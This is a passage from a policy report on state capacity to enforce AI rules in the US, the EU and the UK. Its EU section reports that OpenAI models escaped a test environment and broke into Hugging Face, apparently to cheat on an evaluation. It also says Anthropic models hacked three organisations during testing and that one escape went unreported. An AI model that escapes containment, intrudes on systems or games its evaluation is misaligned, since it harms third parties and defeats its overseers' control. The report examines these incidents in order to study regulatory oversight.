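Biden's 2023 order started a government-wide hiring drive, and by July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 recruits. In 2025, under Trump, the government cut its workforce. In March GSA closed 18F, an in-house team that had helped agencies build and buy software. In December OPM announced the US Tech Force, a programme to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Even if the programme fills every place, its recruits will at first know less about agencies' systems and contracts than the people who left, and many will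 leave soon after they have learned.

Permission to hire does not guarantee staff either. The Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Department of Defense reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person in the office, compared with about 38 if all ten posts had been filled. The military services do some of this work themselves, so the ratio is only a rough measure of the workload.

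GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review, found that the department had problems with staffing and collaboration on responsible AI. It recommended that the department address its staffing needs and define roles in the forum where officials discuss these issues. The vacancies could reflect a difficult job market. Filling them may also have been a low priority, given that the department's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first.

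Staff cuts can also directly undermine these duties. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a person in the loop for AI tasks was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access to other systems and continuous monitoring. At the same event, a Customs and Border Protection official favoured keeping people involved. Rojas was giving his own view, and many routine tasks may not need human review, but OMB still requires human oversight of high-impact systems. An agency without enough reviewers would have to break that rule, stop using some of those systems or classify fewer systems as high-impact.

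## The EU AI Act: a small office and the largest AI developers

The rules for US federal agencies bind the government and the companies that want to sell to it. The European Union's AI Act also binds the companies that build the most capable AI models, wherever they are headquartered. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission with a little over 140 staff, supervises them. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which have far more money and technical staff than the office does.

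### What it takes to use each power

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) defines as risks of large-scale harm. These include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the office could not punish providers for ignoring them.

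Articles 91 to 93 of the Act now let the office demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The Commission can also impose fines.

Demanding documents is the easiest of these. Officials must know which companies provide a covered model, write questions precise enough to expose a vague reply, and understand the answers. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The office can therefore act against an uncooperative company without first proving that its model is dangerous. But it can punish a misleading answer only if someone notices that it is misleading.

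An evaluation takes much more, because the office needs access to the right version of the model, enough computing power, suitable tests and people who know how to run them. A model may fail a test of hacking skill because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it poor tools and instructions. An inexperienced evaluator can't tell which is the cause and may clear a dangerous model.

To request a correction, officials must know what would fix the problem and how to check that the provider has made the fix. They can ask a provider to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says a provider could just say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. He suggests measures to prevent the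 next incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has solved its safety problems.

A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. To defend a fine in court, the office needs lawyers who can use technical findings to prove a violation.

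### Counting the staff

Published figures for the office's size count different groups of people. The best source is a reply to the European Parliament from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower press figure. *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) and *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (Transformer, autumn 2025) cover earlier years. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, called for a much larger staff in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). So did eight think tanks, in a letter that appears in the Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

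| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | Whole office, as planned for June 2024 | Law Society of Ireland |
| About 85 | Whole office in December 2024, with about 30 working on the AI Act | Voss |
| More than 125 | Whole office in autumn 2025, with a plan to reach 160 by the end of the year | Transformer |
| More than 140 | Whole office in mid-2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
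| More than 40 | Safety unit in mid-2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | Unit that evaluates models, July 2026 | Stan |
| 160 | Think tanks' target for 2030 for the team of 36 | AI Founders |
| More than 200 | Voss's target for the end of 2025 for the compliance and safety units together | Voss |

The figures of 36 and "more than 40" probably refer to the same unit, and vacancies or different dates could explain the gap. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), *The New York Times* put the safety unit at about 40 staff in late September 2026. The two figures of 160 are not comparable, because the Commission planned 160 staff for the whole office and the think tanks want 160 for the enforcement team alone.

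The office grew by about two-thirds in the year and a half after December 2024, which fits the view that capacity follows once a law has passed. But the staff that the Commission had announced for June 2024 were not confirmed until 2026. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office will add 38 people to monitor AI companies. Some of these posts may belong to an earlier plan for 53 new staff, described in MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

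Pay is one obstacle to hiring. The office's job openings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Transformer cites an estimate from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that the office has €46.5 million in funding, less than half of what Britain's AI institute received at its start.

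More money would remove only some of the obstacles to hiring. Commission staff must be EU citizens, pay scales are rigid, and managers feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford, and has also hired specialists from Google and from Britain's AI institute.

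The 40 or so people in the safety unit share enforcement of the Act with a separate compliance unit, but the office has well over 100 responsibilities. Besides its work on models, it now enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities cover most other systems.

### Help from outside the payroll

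A Scientific Panel of sixty independent experts advises the office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose AI. The Commission appointed the experts in June 2026 for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel gives the office knowledge that it could not easily hire, but part-time advisers cannot run an investigation.

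The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models. The office can use them for skills it needs only occasionally, such as judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Its own staff must still define the task and understand the result. The Gujarat experiment supports having the office select these evaluators itself, because auditors there became more honest once factories no longer chose and paid them.

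Other EU bodies can share the work. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so a separate enforcement team already deals with some of ChatGPT's risks. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that this team and the AI Act team connect their risk assessments. The teams can share evidence, but the Digital Services Act doesn't regulate how companies build or train models.

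The office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers, people with complaints and companies that build products on someone else's model. Complaints achieved little in New York because applicants rarely knew that software had rejected them. An engineer at an AI company, by contrast, may know which test went wrong and whether managers reported it. One well-informed whistleblower could save the office months of work, if engineers trust the channel enough to use it.

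The code of practice reduces the office's work in a different way. The Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is so broad that officials could argue with a company for years over what it requires. The voluntary code gives detailed guidance on how to comply. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Soares reports that signatories commit to steps such as reassessing risks after a serious incident, reporting cyber incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. It is far easier for an official to check whether a company reassessed a risk after an incident than to judge whether its risk management is good enough in general.

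The code and the law probably strengthen each other. Companies have a reason to sign the code because those that don't must show that they comply with the law in some other way, and officials can use the code to decide what to look for. But *Regulating AI Agents* warns that companies' wide discretion and the industry's role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

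Martino Lena identifies a related gap in that nothing compels developers to disclose that they themselves decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. It would also let the office compare companies that currently describe their safety work in different terms.

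### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they did it to cheat on OpenAI's evaluation. At the end of the month, two days before the office gained its enforcement powers, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing.

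| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 August | The office's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The office sends its first formal requests for information |
| October | The office sends questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | The press reports that the Commission wants more details from both companies |
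| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open in December or January |

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* covers the talks in July. The AI Office sent its requests of 24 August to more than 30 providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that those with the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

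OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is modest evidence that the office has expertise, since its officials had to understand the documents well enough to see what was missing.

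The Commission's later questions were more specific. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission took two years from opening formal proceedings against the social network X to fining it. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 would end in December 2028, by which time both companies will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

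### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents happened, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption explicitly does not cover real-world testing. It is unclear which rule applies when a model breaks out of a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

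The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On this reading, a company that fails to assess the risk of its model escaping can break the law before releasing it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the planned investigations made a similar argument to Bloomberg. A supporter of this reading could add that an escape turns a contained test into a real-world one, which the exemption doesn't cover.

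Opponents can reply that companies choose whether to test in the real world, and that neither company chose to. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel also describes the Act as product legislation, centered on when a company places something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing.

The broad reading fits the law's purpose better, because a duty to prevent loss of control is of little use if it starts only after the most dangerous tests are over. But a court may give more weight to the wording of the exemption. The exemption would be much harder to invoke if a model was already on the EU market when it escaped. That may be true of one of the two OpenAI models, which Stan describes as a flagship.

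More staff could help the office argue its case, but only the EU's courts or legislators can clarify the text. The incidents also happened before 2 August, when the office gained the power to punish, so a fine may depend partly on what the companies did afterwards.

### Staff shortages and political caution

Before August, the office's main problem was a lack of authority. Hiring more engineers would not have let it test a model that the developer was free to withhold. The Commission spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, before the company agreed in June. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to one of its models while Anthropic held back. A Commission spokesperson said the office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

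The office now has that authority but has barely begun to use it. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies. The office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, so it had enough staff for the easiest step. It is still unknown whether it has enough for an evaluation or a contested fine.

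Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but that the Commission must give it political backing, resources and technical expertise. *The New York Times* reported that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. Neither statement identifies a case that the office dropped for lack of staff, which would be the strongest evidence that it lacks capacity.

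Political caution is harder to observe. The AI Office is not an independent agency, so commissioners who also deal with trade and industry can influence how strictly it enforces the Act. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July. The newspaper also reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. Voss, a member of von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

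However, the Commission fined Google despite the risk of retaliation, and it questioned two of the best-known American AI companies within three months of gaining its powers. Sending questions carries little political risk, though. A better test will come if the office finds a violation and commissioners must decide whether to punish it.

In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, the exemption probably limits the office more than staffing does. OpenAI has admitted the main facts, and two investigations should not overwhelm an office of 140 people. Staffing matters more for incidents that companies don't disclose, because someone has to find them.

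### The case for a small office

The office may not need to be large, because it can concentrate on a few companies. If a serious evaluation takes four specialists three months, then 20 of the 40 people in the safety unit, working on nothing else, could complete 20 evaluations a year. That would be enough to cover five developers that each release a new model every three months. Thirty developers releasing at the same rate would need 120 evaluations a year and 120 specialists.

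The office already seems to be setting priorities. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the first requests left out some providers because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them. New York City could not set priorities this way without knowing which employers used hiring software. The AI Office also avoids the delays caused by slow national authorities in cross-border data protection cases.

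Companies do much of the remaining work. They run the tests, write the risk assessments and pay for both, while the office reads the results and looks for gaps. Companies can be fined for misleading answers, so one with a turnover in the billions takes a large risk if it lies about something that officials, a whistleblower or a later incident could expose.

This approach depends on companies reporting what goes wrong. In May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI did not file the report the Act requires, as the Commission later acknowledged. The duty to report already applied, but the office could not yet impose fines, so the threat of fines may improve reporting in future. Still, even a larger team would have missed the incident if it had only read the company's documents.

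An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, asks for the capacity to check what companies declare, including how much computing power they use and how their models perform in evaluations. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams could see problems that don't appear in companies' reports, but placing four people at each of five companies would take half of the safety unit's current staff.

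## The EU AI Act: national authorities, missing standards and postponed duties

The AI Office deals mainly with model developers, but much of the AI Act concerns products that companies and public bodies use every day. National authorities have to enforce most of the rules for these products. The strictest of these rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education and credit, and safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and robot-assisted surgery as examples.

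The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, took effect and postponed them by 16 months. The main reasons legislators gave were that technical standards and national authorities were late. In effect, they decided that this part of the law could not yet work without more support.

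### How the rules apply to a hiring tool

Under the Act, a company that sells employers a program for ranking job applicants is a provider. It must assess and reduce the program's risks, use suitable data and check it for bias, write technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. It also needs a quality management system, meaning internal procedures that keep the product compliant. Employers must follow the provider's instructions and have a competent person oversee the program.

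These duties are broad, and the Act doesn't choose among the competing definitions of fairness. Harmonised technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements it covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standards, but must then show in some other way that they comply.

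The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need assessment by an outside body. A market surveillance authority therefore makes the first independent check of a hiring tool, after it is on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can examine documents, datasets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them.

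| Link in the chain | What happens without it | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's duties | The Act doesn't require the vendor to look for bias, though discrimination law still applies | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Technical standards | The vendor chooses its own test, and authorities must judge it against the Act's general wording | One published by October 2026 |
| Outside assessment | No change, because hiring tools don't need it | Not required |
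| Market surveillance authority | Nobody in that country can use the Act to inspect the vendor's records or answer a complaint | Missing or incomplete in many countries in June 2026 |

The last two links work differently for a surgical robot. A national notifying authority approves and monitors assessment bodies, and one of those bodies may have to check the robot before anyone can sell it. The manufacturer loses sales if no approved body exists, but the vendor of a hiring tool keeps selling if there is no market surveillance authority, and applicants bear the risk. Industry therefore has a stronger reason to push for assessment bodies than for inspectors.

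The Act partly avoids New York's problem of telling exempt companies from violators. A provider may decide that a tool in a listed area poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. The provider must then document that decision and register the tool in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. A provider that ignores the Act would still be hard to find.

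The Act also addresses the lack of data on race that made New York's audits unreliable. It lets providers of high-risk systems process this data, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to employers and other users but didn't require them to use it.

### Two missed deadlines for standards

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, while the rest were still in development.

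A quality management standard helps a vendor organise its compliance work, but the vendor also needs to know which bias test to run. Suppose it compares error rates between men and women and finds no difference. One national authority might accept that test, while another might require a comparison of selection rates and order changes to the same program. The vendor could comply with the Act without a standard that specifies the test, but it would face more legal risk and might have to redo its work.

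Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline, and a provider that follows them gets the same presumption. But legislators listed delays in common specifications and other guidance among their reasons for the postponement. Writing the specifications would have required specialists whom the Commission was already struggling to hire. It might also have produced rules that the standards bodies later contradicted.

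The shortage extends beyond the state to the bodies that write the standards. CEN and CENELEC are private associations that rely heavily on industry experts, and the Commission can request a standard but can't make them finish it. A larger budget for national inspectors would not have solved the problem of missing standards.

### How many countries have an authority

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), an overview of national plans, found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission's public list named single points of contact, the authorities that represent each country, for only eight of the 27 members.

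According to a more detailed tracker from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority as of 17 June 2026. Another 12 had appointed only one or had announced or proposed their choices, and six had appointed none. The Commission's count was low partly because of slow paperwork, since its list left out Denmark, Finland and Hungary, which had already made their designations. But three of the eight contact points on the list were awaiting final national approval.

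The most recent broad count suggests much more progress. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published by Ireland's ADAPT research centre on 1 September, lists 72 bodies in the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and classes only 6.6% of these countries as "pending or undefined". But it also assigns a governance model to Austria and Belgium, which had not appointed either kind of authority in June. Unless both acted over the summer, its figures partly describe who is expected to enforce the Act. By late 2026 most countries had probably chosen an authority, but fewer had given it full legal powers.

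Even a formal designation can be incomplete. The tracker lists Denmark among the nine finished countries because a Danish law designated its authorities in August 2025. But on 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still lacked national supervision and a complaint route. The 2025 law may have covered only some of the Act's rules, leaving newer ones, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, without a supervisor.

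The lack of a market surveillance authority also affects existing bodies. All 27 countries have named authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and these can ask for a provider's documentation. The Omnibus now directs such requests to the market surveillance authority. In June, Austria had 19 rights authorities on the Commission's list but no market surveillance authority. Rights authorities keep any powers they have under other laws.

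### Ireland's 15 regulators and Spain's new agency

Countries can organise their authorities almost as they like. Ireland gave the work to 15 existing bodies, and in September 2025 its government described itself as one of the few fully ready to enforce the rules (Euronews, 2025). Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner.

| | Ireland | Spain | Cyprus |
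|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 15 existing bodies | AESIA, with some sector regulators | Communications commissioner |
| Contact point | Enterprise minister, until a National AI Office takes over | AESIA | Communications commissioner |
| Approval of assessment bodies | Four authorities | A government directorate, under a draft law | Communications commissioner |
| Status in June 2026 | Both kinds of authority designated | Draft law pending | Both kinds of authority designated |

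A medicines regulator already understands medical devices and knows the companies that make them, which favours the Irish approach. But AI specialists are scarce. If a country can recruit 30, a single agency can form a team to test hiring tools, while 15 regulators would have two each. Hiring software also crosses sectors, since banks, hospitals and railways may all use the same program. Ireland planned to open its National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate the work, and such an office could also employ specialists for the regulators to share.

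Spain set up its agency in 2023, before the Act was final, which fits the view that capacity should come before law. Three years later, it still had only a draft of the law that would complete its system. Ireland granted legal powers in 2025 and left its central office until later, so both countries still needed the step they had postponed.

Neither the tracker nor Cabas Arráiz's mapping records budgets or staff. They show that Ireland has 15 responsible bodies, but not whether any of them employs someone who can test a hiring program. A country with one well-staffed agency could have more regulatory capacity than a country with many designated regulators.

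### Can anyone enforce the funding clause?

Article 70 of the Act requires countries to give their authorities adequate money, technical resources, infrastructure and staff. The authorities must have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The European Commission noted in a letter to a member state that each country had to report its authorities' financial and human resources by 2 August 2025. Countries must report again every two years, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

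If a country breaks this duty, the Commission can start an infringement procedure and eventually take the country to the EU's Court of Justice. The case is simple when a country has named no authority. In April 2026, eight months after the deadline, the Commission still warned only, on its website, that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against such countries.

A case about inadequate resources would be much harder to win. Suppose a country has two officials to supervise 300 hiring tools. The Commission would have to persuade the court that two are too few, although the Act sets no ratio and the officials could reply that they check the riskiest products first. The court can normally impose a financial penalty only if the country ignores an earlier ruling, so a case begun in 2027 might not lead to a penalty for years.

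A rejected job applicant has even less chance of enforcing the clause. EU law sometimes lets people claim damages from a state that seriously breaks its obligations. But the applicant would have to prove that Article 70 gives individuals rights, and that a better-staffed authority would have prevented the loss. In practice, such a clause mainly helps an agency head argue for funding in budget negotiations. The data protection law has a similar clause, and most of the authorities enforcing it still said they lacked resources years later.

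The Omnibus did not address this problem. Legislators added a clause requiring adequate resources for the AI Office, but made it subject to the ordinary budget procedure. They changed Article 70 only where it deals with advice to companies. They introduced no new funding, deadline or sanction for national authorities, whose lateness was one of the stated reasons for the delay.

### From a readiness test to fixed dates

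The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date in case this took too long. Parliament preferred fixed dates, which it said would give companies predictability, and adopted this position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

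| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The new dates for high-risk systems are the latest dates the Commission's proposal allowed. Under that proposal, duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that support was ready. If it had done so in January 2027, hiring vendors would have had to comply in July. They now have until December, regardless of when support is ready. Parliament gave up a possible earlier start in exchange for fixed dates, although the original Act had also set fixed dates and legislators moved them.

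### Training, sandboxes and help for small companies

Besides prohibitions and duties, the Act has always included several kinds of support, most of which the Omnibus changed.

From February 2025, the Act required companies that provide or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough, which it calls AI literacy. The Omnibus now requires them only to "take measures to support" AI literacy and says they need not guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. A company can probably comply by offering a short course, even if the recruiters who take it learn nothing about the hiring tool they operate. Legislators argued that the stricter duty burdened small companies. To offset the weaker duty, the Commission and national governments must help companies train people, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

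A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under an authority's supervision for a limited time before selling it. A hiring vendor could use one to learn which bias test officials will accept. Officials would also see how hiring programs work before judging one in an enforcement case. Lithuania has launched pilots, and the AI Office may now open a sandbox for systems it supervises. But a country that waits until August 2027 to open its sandbox will leave hiring vendors only four months before their duties begin. Sandboxes also need the same specialists as inspections, so an understaffed authority may have to choose between them.

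Small companies can use simpler documentation and get priority access to some sandboxes. The Omnibus lets more of them simplify their quality management and extends other concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small business. The Commission still has to create the simplified documentation form, and the Omnibus sets no deadline for it.

Some help is already available to vendors, but it does not include guidance on which bias test will satisfy an inspector. The Commission runs a service desk that answers questions about the Act and a voluntary programme, the AI Pact, for companies that want to comply early. An advisory forum of companies and civil society groups adopted its rules of procedure only at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk.

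### Sensible sequencing or a weaker law

Supporters of the delay can point to the missing standards and authorities. If the duties had started in August 2026, careful vendors would have paid for compliance work that a later standard might have made useless, while careless ones would have faced little risk of inspection in countries without an authority. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the deal as a way to prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the Act's main provisions. The Omnibus also sets deadlines for some of the missing guidance, including August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law. It temporarily lets existing assessment bodies for products such as medical devices check AI systems, and it strengthens the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises.

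Critics of the delay also have good evidence, because it has a lasting effect. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must comply immediately. The original Act had this exemption, but the delay extended it to products launched during the additional 16 months. Hiring software changes often, so many tools will eventually lose the exemption. Until then, vendors have a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

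Other changes are unrelated to late standards. The maximum fine under the high-risk rules, as under the rules for models, is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the Omnibus changed this to whichever is lower. If such a company has a turnover of €100 million, its maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. If compliance costs €300,000 and the company expects any fine to be the maximum, compliance is worthwhile only if the chance of a fine is at least 10%, up from 2%. The lower maximum will remain after every standard is ready. The softer literacy duty is also permanent, and it replaced a rule that had already applied for more than a year.

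Missing capacity did not stop the same legislators from acting quickly on a harm they considered urgent. In the Omnibus they banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the law did. Many cases will be obvious, since some apps exist for no other purpose. But the ban also covers general image generators without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and judging those safeguards takes technical expertise. National authorities must enforce much of the ban, even though some countries were still setting theirs up.

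The record supports sequencing as an explanation for the new dates, and weakening as an explanation for several of the other changes. It is harder to say why the support was late. Uuk summarises reporting by *The New York Times* which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Governments that worried about burdening industry had little reason to hurry, and their delay later helped justify postponing the duties. That would make the missing capacity partly a result of weak political support. But it doesn't show that any government held back deliberately, and some may have struggled to pass a law or divide the work among ministries.

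The Omnibus provides no further extension if standards or authorities are late again. In that case, vendors of AI hiring tools will have to comply in December 2027 without them, unless the Commission persuades Parliament and the member states to pass another delay.

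## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise without a statute

The EU gave its AI Office legal duties first and is still hiring the people to carry them out. Britain, by contrast, has no general AI law, but since November 2023 it has paid researchers to test the most advanced models, often before their public release. The AI Security Institute can't demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone, so it depends on companies' consent. Its record helps show how much state capacity can achieve without a law.

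### A start-up inside the government

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute at the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, building on a taskforce that had begun earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the public spending on the grounds that developers test their own systems but to no common standard, and that only governments have the sensitive knowledge that national security tests require. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, but Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

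The AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, which also announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. It advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, well above the AI Office's pay but far below what the top AI companies offer.

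The institute says it designed itself "like a startup in the government". Its former interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister. *Reflections on AISI*, by a departing research leader, mentions very senior officials' interest in hearing from recruits as another attraction of the job. Researchers who could earn more elsewhere may accept lower pay for that influence.

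### What companies have shared

The institute obtains models through voluntary arrangements with each developer, such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The public record of its access is patchy:

| Date | Models | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Several leading models | Tested after release |
| Late 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 | Before release |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Before release |
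| Early September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Before release |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Withheld |

The entry for Mythos and Fable comes from a House of Lords exchange on AI and national security, in which a minister said that few organisations had such access. The European Commission had to wait months for access to Mythos. Like Britain, it could not yet compel Anthropic to provide it, so Britain's advantage probably came from its expertise and working relationships.

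Consent can also give testers unusually deep access. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute ran both OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. With safeguards on, a model may refuse to attack anything, and the tester then learns little about its skill. The institute built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and reviewed its security. Both models broke into it without human help.

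In return, companies learn about weaknesses in their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. OpenAI might have found some of these weaknesses itself, and no public record shows how often the institute's tests have changed or delayed a release.

The institute's published work reaches people who have no access to the models. It released its testing software, Inspect, for free and published a study of how chatbots persuade people in the journal *Science*. It also tests open-weight models, which it can do without any company's permission because anyone can download them. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of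 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A government can use these figures to estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

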